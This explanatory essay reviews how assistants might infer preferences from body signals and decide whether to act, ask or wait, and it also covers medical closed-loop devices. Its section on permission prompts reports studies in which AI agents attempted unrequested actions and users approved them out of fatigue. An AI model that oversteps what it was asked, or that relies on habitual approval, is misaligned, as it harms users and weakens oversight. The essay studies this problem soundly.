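Heart rate and skin temperature are only loosely connected to choices, so some researchers have looked for preferences in brain activity. Davis, Spapé and Ruotsalo (2021), in *Collaborative Filtering with Preferences Inferred from Brain Signals*, recorded EEG from 31 people in Helsinki as they looked at 240 computer-generated faces, two per second. Participants made a mental note of each face they found attractive and later clicked on those faces. They did this in three blocks, and a face's rating was the number of times the person picked it, from 0 to 3. The researchers then trained software on each person's brain responses and ratings to predict a face's rating from a single response.

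They also tried collaborative filtering, which shopping and film sites use to recommend what people with similar tastes have liked. With ratings inferred from everyone's EEG, their neural network's error fell from 0.41 to 0.29. This suggests noisy brain data could be useful for recommendations, but the gain came from other people's tastes, so it doesn't mean one person's EEG revealed more than before.

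Davis, Spapé and Ruotsalo (2022), in *Contradicted by the Brain*, asked whether brain responses reflect degrees of preference. The sample, the images and the number of usable responses match those in the 2021 paper, so this is apparently a new analysis of the same recordings rather than an independent confirmation. The response over the back of the head grew with the rating. The researchers measured prediction by AUC, the probability that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one.

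*Decoding Workload and Agreement From EEG During Spoken Dialogue With Conversational AI* (Mihić Zidar, Klug and colleagues, 2026), a pilot study using conversation rather than pictures, examined whether brain signals could give AI systems feedback without anyone having to rate their answers. It tested four men, two for mental workload and two for "agreement". To train the workload model, participants alternated between continuous subtraction and rest. To train the agreement model, they watched a cursor jump around a grid and judged whether each jump brought it acceptably closer to a target.

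| Study | What the software predicted | People | Result | Chance level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davis and colleagues, 2021 | The person's own rating of a face | 31 | Error of 0.35 to 0.41 | Error of 0.53 |
| Davis and colleagues, 2022 | The person's own rating of a face | 31 | Mean AUC of 0.70 in the text, 0.66 in a caption | 0.50 |
| Mihić Zidar and colleagues | Subtraction or rest | 2 | 68% and 81% correct | 54% |
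| Mihić Zidar and colleagues | Cursor moving towards or away from the target | 2 | 67% and 64% correct | 56% |

For the pilot study, the chance level is the accuracy a model had to exceed to be significantly better than guessing. In both face studies, the better model, or the only model if the study had just one, beat chance for 28 of the 31 people.

The participants in the pilot then talked to an AI system. In a ten-round spelling contest with increasingly hard words, estimated workload rose significantly for one man. For the other, it rose and then fell, perhaps because he gave up on the hardest words. The agreement model did worse. Participants heard 60 sentences whose endings ranged from expected to odd, such as someone tasting mold in a soup. The model's output fluctuated constantly, with no clear response to the final words, so the researchers did not calculate its accuracy.

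The model learned to detect whether a cursor moved towards its target, and the dialogue tested whether a word was expected. Even a working version would not have measured agreement in the ordinary sense, because a listener can expect an answer they disagree with or be pleased by one that surprises them.

The face studies are better evidence, but two features of their design probably made the software's task easier. Participants were actively looking for attractive faces, and the brain response it measured is known to grow when people spot something they are looking for. The software may therefore have detected a deliberate decision the person had just made, which is easier than reading a preference from someone idly scrolling. Each face also appeared six times. The 2022 study tested the software on held-out brain responses but apparently trained it on other responses to the same faces, so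 some of its success could come from recognizing faces.

Researchers also trained all of these face models on what people said they liked, and scored them against the same kind of answers. Such a test cannot show that a model is more accurate than the answers, because the best possible score is a perfect match with them.

### Why a person's answer can be wrong

Some researchers nevertheless think that physiological signals can be more informative than a person's own answer, and there is serious evidence that people misjudge themselves. In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), Nisbett and Wilson describe an experiment in which shoppers chose the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. Shoppers picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. None of them mentioned position as a reason, and when asked whether it had influenced them, nearly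 all said no.

In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005), Johansson and colleagues asked people which of two photographed faces they found more attractive. They then secretly swapped the photographs, handed people the one they had not chosen, and asked why they had chosen it. Most people didn't notice the switch, and many explained why they preferred a face they had just rejected.

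People also mispredict what they will enjoy. *Underestimating Nearby Nature* (Nisbet and Zelenski, 2011) found that people underestimated how much they would enjoy a short walk outdoors. People adjust their answers depending on who is listening, too. In *Sensitive Questions in Surveys* (2007), Tourangeau and Yan report that people admit to more drug use and other embarrassing behaviour when they answer on a computer than when they talk to an interviewer.

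Brain activity has predicted sales better than stated opinion in at least one case. In *A Neural Predictor of Cultural Popularity*, Berns and Moore (2012) scanned the brains of 27 adolescents while they listened to songs by little-known artists. Activity in a brain region involved in reward correlated modestly with how well the songs sold over the next three years, but the adolescents' own ratings did not.

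These findings are a good reason not to treat every answer as final, but they don't all support relying on physiological signals instead. Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers were wrong about why they had chosen a pair of stockings, but an assistant mostly needs to know what someone wants, not why. The photograph experiment suggests that some preferences are too weak for any method to recover, since people readily defended a choice they hadn't made. If social pressure distorts an answer, asking in private may be enough. When someone says "keep the meeting" because a manager is standing nearby, a message an hour later would be a simpler check than a pulse reading.

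The strongest reason to consult evidence beyond what people say they want is that they sometimes mispredict how they will feel. If a wearer dreads a weekly meeting but usually feels good afterwards, a record of past meetings might predict their experience better than they can. But the record would have to show whether the experience was pleasant, which wearables detect poorly. A short question after each meeting would probably work better.

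### Testing a hidden preference

Anyone who claims that the body has revealed a preference the person denies needs evidence independent of both the signal and the denial, such as what the person chooses next month or how satisfied they are later. Song sales were independent in this sense, but they reflect what millions of buyers liked, so they don't show that any of the adolescents secretly liked a song they had rated badly.

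The 2022 face study has the same problem. Davis and colleagues took only the faces that a participant had never picked and ranked them by their popularity with the whole group. They tested whether the participant's brain responses could separate the top third from the bottom third. Six people had no suitable data. For the other 25, the mean AUC was 0.60, and 13 had results better than chance. The researchers conclude that brain responses can contradict what people say they prefer.

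The evidence suggests only that some people's brains respond differently to popular and unpopular faces, even when the person picked neither. Hidden attraction could explain this, but so could recognizing that other people would find the face attractive. The researchers themselves raise the possibility that a participant thought a face was attractive but not their type. The popular faces may also have looked different from the unpopular ones. For instance, faces that looked older than the participants were less likely to get a high predicted preference. If a dating app treated these responses as the user's real taste, it would keep suggesting people whom most other users liked but the user had turned down.

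A fairer test would show each participant the rejected faces again weeks later, perhaps with more time to decide, and check whether the EEG response had predicted a change of mind. If it had, it would have revealed something about that person that their first answer did not.

### Wanting and liking

The word "preference" can also refer to two different processes in the brain. The neuroscientist Kent Berridge distinguishes liking, the pleasure of having something, from wanting, the pull towards getting it. The two usually go together, but experiments can separate them. In *What Is the Role of Dopamine in Reward* (1998), Berridge and Robinson describe rats that had lost almost all of their dopamine, a chemical messenger. The rats stopped eating and would have starved without tube feeding. Yet when researchers put sugar water in their mouths, the rats licked their lips as normal rats do, which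 showed that they still liked sugar even though they no longer wanted it.

Wanting can also increase without an increase in pleasure. Wyvell and Berridge (2000), in *Intra-Accumbens Amphetamine Increases the Conditioned Incentive Salience of Sucrose Reward*, injected rats with a drug that raises dopamine in part of the brain's reward system. When a cue for sugar appeared, the rats worked much harder to get it, but their facial reactions to the taste showed no extra pleasure. Robinson and Berridge explain addiction similarly, arguing that cues trigger an increasingly strong urge for a drug that the person may hardly enjoy any more.

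A system that learns from bodily excitement could easily confuse an urge with enjoyment. If someone's pulse rises whenever a gambling app sends a notification, the rise may reflect a strong urge, and an assistant that opened the app would serve that urge whether or not the person enjoyed gambling. Attention is similarly ambiguous. *Modeling User Preferences via Brain-Computer Interfacing* (Leiva, Traver and colleagues, 2024) supports inferring preferences from brain signals, but notes that people may attend to something only because it stands out or is outrageous.

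### When one person has two preferences

Wanting and liking at least have different signatures in a laboratory, but it can be impossible to tell from data on ordinary behaviour which preference produced it. In *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (2022), Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan analyse this problem for online platforms. In their model, the platform's only data is how long the user stays. The user has an impulsive side, which keeps watching if the last video was tempting enough, and a reflective side, which weighs the value of watching against other uses of the time.

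As a simplified example, suppose each video takes up time that the user's reflective side values at 1 point, and the first five videos are worth 3 points each. A user who stops there gains 5 × (3 − 1) = 10 points. If the platform makes its videos more tempting, the user may watch 12 more that are worth nothing, losing 12 points and ending the evening with a net loss of 2. A platform that treats viewing time as preference would count this as a success because viewing time has more than tripled, even though the user's reflective side might prefer to delete the app.

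More data of the same kind would not solve this, because a longer session can mean either better videos or stronger temptation. Adding a pulse sensor might make things worse if temptation raises the pulse, since the two measurements would then seem to confirm each other. It is more useful to have evidence from times when the temptation is absent, such as what users say the next morning, whether they come back after a week away, or what time limit they set before they start watching. This evidence also has biases, since people can set stricter limits than they really want. But it can show what users want on reflection, and collecting most of it involves asking them.

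## How a system can decide whether to act, ask or wait

An assistant cannot be certain what its wearer wants from body signals or past behaviour, so it has to choose a response based on a probability. Several current designs build on an approach that Eric Horvitz described in 1999. His paper, *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, presents LookOut, a Microsoft Research program that worked alongside the Outlook email and calendar software. LookOut read each message the user opened and estimated the probability that the user would want to check the calendar or schedule an appointment. Depending on that probability, it did nothing, asked whether the user wanted help, or filled in an appointment for the user to check. If the user ignored a question, LookOut apologized and disappeared without acting.

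### The expected-utility rule

Expected utility is the average value of a choice, with each possible outcome weighted by its probability. Horvitz starts from four outcomes, since the system either acts or doesn't and the person either wants the action or doesn't. He gives each outcome a value and has the system choose the option with the higher expected utility, then adds asking as a third option. Only the differences between acting and not acting matter here, so one can set the value of doing nothing to zero. That leaves four quantities:

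- p is the probability that the person wants the action.
- B is the benefit of acting if they do.
- L is the loss from acting if they do not.
- c is the cost of asking.

Suppose the person always answers correctly and the system does what they say. The three options are then worth:

waiting = 0

acting = pB − (1 − p)L

asking = pB − c

Asking brings the same benefit as acting and avoids the loss, but it costs c every time. It is better than waiting when pB is greater than c, which means that p is above c/B. It is better than acting when (1 − p)L is greater than c, which means that p is below 1 − c/L. Asking is therefore the best option when

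c/B < p < 1 − c/L

If the downside of asking is so large that no value of p satisfies both conditions, the system only has to choose between acting and waiting. Acting is then better when p is above L/(L + B).

These thresholds depend on the situation. Horvitz notes that an unwanted action does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else, which raises L, and failing to help does more harm when the user is in a hurry, which raises B. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (2026) applies the same reasoning to programming assistants and suggests estimating how disruptive an interruption would be from signs such as idle time, editing pace and the calendar. For a stress-sensing watch, c may well be highest when there is most reason to ask, because a stressed person has little attention to spare.

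### From a detector's accuracy to a decision

When the wearer rarely wants a change, p can be much lower than the detector's accuracy. Suppose the smartwatch assistant correctly flags 80 percent of the evenings when its wearer wants a change (its sensitivity) and correctly ignores 80 percent of the others (its specificity). Suppose also that the wearer wants a change on 10 percent of evenings (the base rate). In 1,000 evenings, the assistant flags 80 of the 100 when the wearer wants a change and 180 of the other 900. When it flags an evening, the probability that the wearer wants a change is therefore 80/260, or about 0.31.

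The table compares this probability with a much higher one, for both the lights and the meeting. The values of B, L and c are invented, based on the assumptions that a question about the lights is as annoying as a wrong guess, and that wrongly cancelling a meeting does five times as much harm as rightly cancelling it does good.

| Decision | p | Waiting | Asking | Acting | Best option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
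| Dim the lights (B = 2, L = 1, c = 1) | 0.31 | 0 | −0.38 | −0.07 | Wait |
| Dim the lights | 0.90 | 0 | 0.80 | 1.70 | Act |
| Cancel the meeting (B = 10, L = 50, c = 1) | 0.31 | 0 | 2.10 | −31.40 | Ask |
| Cancel the meeting | 0.90 | 0 | 8.00 | 4.00 | Ask |

For the lights, asking is never best, and the assistant should act once p exceeds one third. For the meeting, it should ask whenever p is between 0.10 and 0.98. For p to exceed 0.98 while the assistant still detects 80 of the 100 evenings, it could raise no more than one false alarm in the other 900, compared with 180 now.

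This calculation assumes that the detector responds directly to what the wearer wants. If it detects only stress, and stressed wearers want the change half the time, p falls to about 0.15. The assistant should still ask about the meeting, because the burden of a question is small compared with the possible benefit.

Designers can also reduce the harm from a wrong guess instead of improving the sensor. When LookOut couldn't identify the day of an appointment, it displayed the whole week and let the user choose, in line with Horvitz's principle of doing less but doing it correctly. A smartwatch assistant could similarly draft a cancellation without sending it. If the assistant guessed wrong, the wearer would only have to delete the draft.

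### A cost for acting without asking

In Horvitz's rule, a correct guess brings the full benefit whether or not the system asked. But a wearer who did want the meeting cancelled might still resent that the assistant never checked. As an illustrative extension of the rule, let r be the cost of acting unasked, which the person bears even when the guess is right:

acting = pB − (1 − p)L − r

Acting now is better than asking only if (1 − p)L + r is less than c. A better sensor brings p closer to 1, which shrinks (1 − p)L but doesn't change r. If r is at least as large as c, no level of accuracy makes acting better than asking.

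With r at 0.5 and p at 0.90, dimming the lights is worth 1.20 and asking is worth 0.80, so the assistant should still act. If r rises to 1, acting is worth only 0.70, so the assistant should ask. When it can't ask, perhaps because the wearer is asleep, it should act rather than wait only if p exceeds (L + r)/(L + B). With r at 0.5, this threshold rises from one third to one half for the lights.

The size of r has to be measured, and permission given in advance could lower it. Whether r belongs in the sum at all is also disputable, since one could treat the lack of permission as a limit on what the system may do rather than as a drawback that benefits can outweigh.

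### When the probability is wrong

The rule works only if p is calibrated, meaning that people want the action on about 90 of every 100 occasions when the system reports 0.90. Accuracy and F1 do not measure calibration. A model can rank evenings well from least to most stressful and still report probabilities that are much too high.

One common cause is that the base rate in the training data differs from the one in real life. LookOut's classifier, for example, initially learned from about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to scheduling. If such messages are rarer in a real inbox, the classifier will overestimate p until someone corrects it or it learns from the user's own mail, which LookOut was able to do. When the smartwatch detector flags an evening, the probability that the evening calls for a change is 0.80 if half of all evenings do, but 0.31 if only 10 percent do. If the true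 rate is 10 percent, an assistant that used 0.80 would dim the lights for an estimated gain of 1.40, when the true average is a loss of 0.07.

Tang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Proactive Service Agents*, a survey of systems that offer help unprompted, warn that the calibration of predictive models gets worse when conditions change. Models that learn in a laboratory and then run on a watch normally face such changes. Recalibrating the model for each new setting would help, but it requires knowing what people in that setting wanted.

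The assistant in *PRISM* (2026) intervenes only when a calibrated probability that the user will accept help exceeds a threshold. The threshold depends on how harmful missed help and false alarms are. The assistant uses extra computation on cases near the threshold, where a small error in that probability could change the decision. On a benchmark for proactive assistants, this design reduced false alarms by 22.78 percent compared with strong alternatives.

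However, the probability that someone will accept help can differ from the probability that they want it. Research on permission prompts shows that people often accept things they have not read. Tang and colleagues advise against maximizing acceptance. A system that learns only from accepted and rejected offers also gets no feedback when it stays silent, so it can't tell whether the user wanted help then.

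### When people approve without reading

The rule assumes that asking protects people from unwanted actions. Suppose instead that the person approves a share a of the unwanted actions when asked, and still approves all the wanted ones. Asking is then worth

asking = pB − (1 − p)aL − c

For the meeting at p = 0.31, this comes to 2.10 − 34.50a, which is negative when a is above about 0.06. The assistant would therefore do better to stay silent than to ask if the wearer approves more than about 6 percent of unwanted cancellations. If the wearer approves everything, asking has the same result as acting, with the added burden of a question.

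The best recent evidence on this problem comes from AI agents that ask permission before taking certain steps while writing software or handling files and email. Users who see too many requests can develop approval fatigue, the habit of approving them without reading them. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Anthropic's coding assistant approve 97 percent of its permission prompts. The same users reject 39 percent of the plans the assistant presents for approval, so they do object when they look closely. Their high approval rate for permission prompts could therefore reflect fatigue, although it could also mean that most requests are harmless.

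Anthropic also paid 1,053 testers to use the assistant and replaced one prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Of these testers, 143 (13.6 percent) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. Anthropic published these figures to support replacing most prompts with automated review. The testers were not working on their own projects, and developers might be more careful with their own files. Still, fatigue can't be the only problem if people fail to refuse a dangerous command about five times out of six even early in a session.

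Many people say they don't read permission requests carefully. Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners and then surveyed a larger group for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026). Of the 107 who answered the questions on permissions, 48 percent said they read requests carefully, 34 percent skimmed them and 21 percent approved them by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only 3 of 16 participants reported reading consent prompts carefully, and 13 chose "Always Allow" to make the prompts go away. Both studies rely on self-report, so the true share of careful readers may be smaller.

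Even an attentive reader would find some prompts hard to judge. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 user reports and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, actions went ahead under automatic approval, which some users had turned on to escape hundreds of prompts per session. In 31, the prompt displayed a command without explaining what it would do to the user's files. A smartwatch prompt that read "Allow calendar change?" would have the same fault, whereas "Cancel tonight's meeting and notify four colleagues?" describes what would happen if the wearer approved.

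People do not necessarily become more careful when a system asks them less often. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 people without a software background supervised an AI agent through a simulated day. The agent attempted 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had requested. One group approved or refused every action, and an automated reviewer decided for a second group. A third group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money or deleting something.

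The third group saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18, but its rate of blocking unrequested actions was 20 percentage points lower than that of the group that decided every time. Its members had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them. Of the 148 unrequested actions that went through in this group, participants had personally approved 133. The experiment shows that people can ask to be consulted and then approve most of what they are consulted about, but it can't show why the group with fewer prompts approved more, because Yan's groups differed in several ways.

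It is uncertain how far these findings apply to a smartwatch, because an assistant that asks one question an evening makes far fewer demands than a coding agent, and most people know more about their own meetings than about an unfamiliar command. Salerno and colleagues also found that 77 percent of practitioners check requests more carefully when they involve writing or deleting files or gaining extra privileges. This suggests that people save their attention for requests that seem risky.

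The expected-utility rule treats each question separately, but they all draw on the wearer's limited attention. If an assistant asks about the lights every evening, its wearer may tap "yes" by habit when it asks about the meeting. The decision to ask a trivial question should therefore take into account the harm to later answers. Repeated approval is also weak evidence for p, and Salerno and colleagues advise against treating it as a stable preference in permission systems.

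### Whose costs and benefits

The values chosen for B, L and c can affect the result more than the sensor does. Suppose p is 0.90 and wrongly cancelling a meeting loses one wearer 50 points but another, whose colleagues are easygoing, only 5. The assistant should ask the first wearer. For the second, acting is worth 8.50 points and asking 8.00, so it should cancel the meeting. A developer who sets a single default will get at least one of them wrong. The developer may also have a reason to set the penalty for an interruption low, for instance if it profits when people use the assistant more.

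Users could change LookOut's default values or directly set the two thresholds for asking and acting. Few people would want to assign a number to an unwanted cancellation, so newer systems offer simpler controls. In *Controlling Proactive Multimodal AI*, Khan, Ali and Huang (2026) tested SpotMe, an assistant that follows a person's screen, speech and mouse activity as they explore data. Users can limit how much it does unprompted. At the highest setting it may help directly, at the middle it may only ask whether help is welcome, and at the lowest it stays silent unless the user asks for something.

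Sixteen people tried SpotMe for about 90 minutes and then chose the setting they would want on their own computer. Seven chose direct help, four chose to be asked first, two chose silence, and three said it depended on the situation. One who preferred direct help thought answering a question each time would become "tedious and annoying". Others wanted to be asked because they needed time to finish their own thoughts. These were first impressions, and SpotMe's help consisted of messages users could ignore. But if people disagree this much about on-screen advice, a single default is unlikely to suit everyone when a system can cancel their meetings.

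Some people who let a system observe them did not want it to act without asking. Nine participants let SpotMe keep using their screen, speech and mouse activity, but four of them allowed it only to ask or stay silent. A wearer might similarly be happy for a watch to record their pulse all day but not want it to do anything with the readings unprompted.

A system can also learn each user's preferences from their reactions. *Deep Personalization* (Shao, Bian and colleagues, 2026) describes Coco, a desktop assistant that counts an accepted offer as a success and a rejected one as a mistake. It also searches past activity for signs that it missed a chance to help, such as the user repeating an operation or getting stuck. In tests with four simulated users, AI models that had not adapted to the user found at most 19 percent of the moments when help was wanted. In a week-long study with ten real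 people, Coco's F1 score rose from 0.199 to 0.515 as it adapted.

This is a large improvement, but a score of 0.515 still means many missed or unwanted offers. Missed opportunities are also inferred from signs such as a repeated operation, when the user may simply be practising. Shao and colleagues acknowledge that such signs do not confirm what the user wanted.

### Designs that separate silence, questions and help

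Current systems differ in the options they can choose from. *PASK* (2026) describes an assistant that can stay silent, give a quick explanation, or use its memory of the user to provide fuller help. Asking whether the user wants help is not one of these three basic responses, but it is an option in SpotMe. Every 15 seconds, SpotMe's language model weighs the strength of the evidence, the expected benefit, and the downsides of staying silent and of stepping in. These correspond roughly to p, B and L, but the model weighs them in words, without calculating a threshold. Separate software then enforces the user's ceiling, regardless of the model's confidence.

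SpotMe also keeps a record of occasions when it decided not to help. Before seeing this record, some participants thought the silent system was slow or was waiting for a question. All 16 later agreed that seeing these decisions helped them understand how the system worked. Several still disagreed with particular decisions, and five could not see how it got from their mouse movements to a conclusion such as "confused". A smartwatch that reported "stress detected, no action taken" could likewise leave users wondering how it had inferred stress.

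Tang and colleagues also separate assisting, such as offering a draft, from acting, such as sending a message. In their framework, the system keeps a record of verified permissions, separate from its estimates of what the person wants. Without permission to act, the system may ask for it but may not act, however large the expected benefit. It must also avoid any action whose risk of severe harm exceeds a fixed limit. Under these rules, the assistant could not cancel the meeting even at p = 0.99 unless the wearer had authorized it.

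Evaluations need to reflect these differences too. *PACT* (2026), which studies when a robot should ask a person what help they need, scores performance with a formula called Clarification Utility:

utility = accuracy / (1 + questions per step)

A robot that asks one question at every step and always helps correctly scores 0.50, while a robot that never asks and gets 60 percent of the steps right scores 0.60. That ranking may be right if a mistake means handing someone the wrong spoon, but it would be wrong for meetings, because the formula counts every mistake equally, however much harm it does.

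### What the system does not know

An assistant can be unsure for several reasons, and a probability alone doesn't show which one applies. An, Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Vision*, argue that a home assistant should respond according to the source of its uncertainty. If its estimate comes mainly from other people's data, it should ask or merely suggest, because it could learn a lot about this user from one answer. If a long record shows that the user's wishes vary, the assistant could choose a reversible option, because more questions will not produce a stable prediction. If a sensor is temporarily unreliable, it should wait for another reading. An and colleagues also suggest letting users set an asking budget, which limits how many questions the assistant may ask.

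The source of an estimate affects how useful an answer will be on later evenings, but it doesn't affect tonight's choice under Horvitz's rule, which depends only on p, the benefits and the costs. Two calibrated estimates of 0.60 therefore lead to the same choice tonight. At p = 0.60, dimming the lights is worth 0.80 and asking is worth 0.20, so an assistant that considered only one evening would never ask. But if the wearer has a fixed preference unknown to the assistant, and tolerates unwanted dimming without correcting it, acting on the guess for 30 evenings is worth 24 points on average. Asking once and then following the answer is worth 30 × 1.20 − 1, or 35. If the wearer's wishes instead vary from evening to evening, the first answer doesn't help on the second evening, and acting on the guess is better than asking.

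An and colleagues' proposal is a vision paper with no user study, so it is unknown whether people would notice or value these distinctions. The proposal requires software that can reliably tell the sources of uncertainty apart. For example, ten inconsistent answers about the lights might mean that the wearer has no settled preference, or that they want bright light only when reading and the assistant can't detect when they are reading.

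Waiting can also be worth more than the zero the simple rule assigns it. Tang and colleagues define its value to include the chance to observe more and act later. Suppose the assistant flags an evening, leaves the lights alone and takes a second reading a few minutes later with the same detector. If the errors in the two readings are independent, it has a 38 percent chance of flagging the evening again, which would raise p from 0.31 to 0.64 and make dimming the lights worth 0.92. Otherwise p falls to 0.10 and the assistant does nothing. Waiting is therefore worth about 0.35 on average, if the short delay does no harm, whereas acting immediately is worth −0.07. The gain would be smaller in practice because the errors are rarely independent, and a brisk walk home, for example, would probably make both readings wrong.

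## Where systems already act on body signals without asking

Some medical devices cannot ask the user before acting. An epilepsy implant responds to abnormal brain activity within about half a second, and an insulin pump has to adjust its dose while its wearer sleeps. Such devices are the best practical case for acting without asking, because trials have measured how much they help. Engineers have also built robots that feed people in response to chewing or facial expressions, and have worked since the 1990s on automation that adapts to an operator's mental state.

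| System | What it measures | What triggers action | What it may change | Who sets the limits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated insulin delivery | Glucose under the skin | Glucose predicted to go too high or too low | Insulin dose | Manufacturer, clinician and user |
| Responsive neurostimulation for epilepsy | Electrical activity in the brain | A pattern linked to seizures | Short bursts of stimulation | Clinician |
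| Adaptive deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease | Brain rhythms linked to slowness and stiffness | Rhythm strength crossing a threshold | Strength of stimulation | Clinician, for each patient |
| Feeding robot that times bites | Chewing, speech and head movement | Signs that the user is ready | When the spoon advances or pauses | Designers |
| Feeding robot that reads faces | Facial expression, head movement and gaze | A change from the user's usual expression | Speed of approach and final distance | Designers |
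| Proposed cockpit monitor | Eyes, heart, brain activity and flying performance | A forecast of a specific error | Displays and alerts, for example | Designers, before use |

### Insulin delivery

People with type 1 diabetes make little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose, so they have to take it. Too little insulin damages the body over years, and too much can cause unconsciousness or death within hours. An automated system connects a glucose sensor to an insulin pump, and its software adjusts the dose every few minutes. In a hybrid system, the user still enters the carbohydrate in each meal because the sensor can't detect food until glucose starts to rise. A fully closed-loop system works without the user entering meals.

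The pump changes the dose without asking, but it can show what it is doing. *Obviously, Nothing’s Gonna Happen in Five Minutes*, a study of young people with diabetes, describes a Control-IQ user who checked a small symbol on the screen to decide whether to have a snack without entering it. The symbol turned orange when the pump was reducing background insulin and red when the pump had stopped it.

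Trials usually report time in range, the share of the day that glucose stays between 70 and 180 milligrams per decilitre. *Efficacy of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems in Pediatric Type 1 Diabetes*, a review, includes a 13-week trial in 102 children aged two to five. Time in range rose from 56.7 to 69.3 percent with Control-IQ, and from 54.9 to 55.9 percent with standard care. The adjusted difference was 12.4 percentage points, or about three hours a day. For type 2 diabetes, *Closed‐Loop Automated Insulin Delivery in Patients With Type 2 Diabetes* (Ali, Bilal and colleagues, 2026) pooled ten randomised trials with a total of 786 people and found a gain of 22 percentage points, or more than five hours a day.

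Fully closed-loop delivery has also worked in people who are hard to treat. *Automated Insulin Delivery for Patients with Type 2 Diabetes* reports a trial in 26 adults on dialysis, whose glucose was in range 52.8 percent of the time with the automated system and 37.7 percent with conventional treatment. They also spent slightly less time with low glucose. One person had a severe low during the automated period, while the algorithm was not running. Participants in such trials know which treatment they are getting, but this is unlikely to affect glucose readings as much as it might affect questionnaire answers.

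Many users describe losing direct control as a relief. In *Lived Experience of Fully Closed-Loop Insulin Delivery in Adults*, people spoke of being "on holiday from diabetes", sleeping better and worrying less about meals. Their diabetes distress scores did not change significantly, although fewer than 20 people completed the questionnaires.

People took time to trust systems that dose insulin automatically. In *Participants' Experiences of, and Views About, Daytime Use*, a study of a hybrid system, people were ambivalent about handing over control and checked the graphs constantly for the first few weeks. One parent planned to watch a son closely because the system was "delivering deadly insulin" day and night. Participants became more confident as they saw it make sensible decisions and respond faster than they could. *Interviews with Indigenous Māori with type 1 diabetes* found the same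 pattern with an open-source system. Some participants overrode it when they had doubts, and later thought this had been counterproductive. Others mistrusted it because they did not understand how it had calculated a dose. In both studies, people could compare what the system did with a glucose reading, so they could judge whether it deserved their trust.

### Responsive stimulation for epilepsy

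Responsive neurostimulation is for people whose seizures continue despite medication. According to *Clinical trials of surgical neuromodulation therapies for epilepsy*, surgeons place a pulse generator in the skull and electrodes in the brain, typically where seizures start. Clinicians program the device to recognise abnormal activity and respond with electrical pulses. At first they aimed to stop seizures from spreading. More recently they have generally set it to respond to abnormal activity between seizures as well, so it stimulates often, including when no seizure was about to happen. No one can therefore tell which pulses were needed, and the case for the device depends on how many seizures people have over months.

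*Closed-loop Neurostimulation* describes the main trial, in which 191 adults received the implant and doctors left the stimulation off for some of them. Over 12 weeks, seizures fell by 37.9 percent in people with active stimulation and by 17.3 percent in the others. The device helped, but without a control group its benefit would have looked about twice as large. In *Closed-loop neuromodulation*, Lu and Miao (2026) give a median reduction of 82 percent after three years among 324 patients, but the lack of a control group is a reason for caution about that figure.

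Haeusermann, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Patient experiences of resection versus responsive neurostimulation for drug-resistant epilepsy*, interviewed 11 people with the implant. They valued being able to have it removed, whereas resection is permanent. None had to approve individual pulses, but one was upset that she could see what the device had recorded only at her appointments every three months. A device can provide this information without asking permission for each action.

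An implant that only gives warnings can also affect someone's sense of control. *Embodiment and Estrangement* reports interviews with six people whose implants predicted seizures and warned them but delivered no stimulation. One "felt more in control" with the implant, while another said it "made me feel I had no control".

### Adaptive deep brain stimulation

Conventional deep brain stimulation for Parkinson's disease sends constant electrical pulses to a region involved in movement. The adaptive version changes the strength of the pulses as brain activity changes. It usually tracks beta rhythms, at 13 to 30 cycles per second, which tend to be stronger when slowness and stiffness are worse.

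*Sensing data and methodology from the Adaptive DBS Algorithm for Personalized Therapy* (Stanslaski, Summers and colleagues, 2024) describes how clinicians set up the device for ADAPT-PD, the largest trial so far. For each patient, they set a lower limit at the weakest stimulation that still controlled symptoms and an upper limit at the strongest that did not cause side effects. Earlier devices could reduce stimulation to zero, which in at least one study sometimes let symptoms return. A fast mode moved between the two limits in a quarter of a second. A slow mode, meant to follow the effects of medication, took two and a half minutes to increase stimulation and five to reduce it. Participants could pause the adaptive mode at any time and return to their old settings.

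*Long-Term Personalized Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson Disease* (2025) enrolled 68 people who were already doing well on constant stimulation. The main test was whether adaptive stimulation made them much worse, measured by how many hours a day their symptoms were well controlled without troublesome involuntary movements. In the slow mode, 91 percent of participants lost less than two of these hours a day, and in the fast mode 79 percent did. The researchers chose the two-hour threshold after the fact, and participants knew they had switched from constant stimulation.

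*Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation for Parkinson's Disease* (Koeglsperger, Scherer and colleagues, 2026) puts the average gain at about 1.4 hours of good on-time a day, but results varied a lot. The slow mode was better than constant stimulation for 22 people and worse for 13. The analysis excluded about a third of those enrolled because they could not tolerate the adaptive modes or their brain signal was too poor. Of the 45 people who entered the long-term phase, 44 stayed on adaptive stimulation, but those who preferred constant stimulation had already left the trial. There is fairly good evidence that adaptive stimulation can run safely at home, but much weaker evidence that it is better than constant stimulation.

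Research on conventional stimulation suggests that patients don't necessarily want to control the device themselves. Merner, Frazier and colleagues (2021), in *Changes in Patients’ Desired Control of Their Deep Brain Stimulation*, followed 52 people with Parkinson's disease from before surgery until six months after it. The patients came to want less control over the settings, not more as the researchers had expected, even as they felt more in control of their lives. The share giving reasons to want no control over the settings rose from 54 to 77 percent. Still, 31 percent gave reasons to want primary control at six months, and one participant did not want "someone else having a remote telling me what to do". These patients had handed control to a clinical team they could talk to, so they might feel differently about an algorithm.

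### What the trials leave unreported

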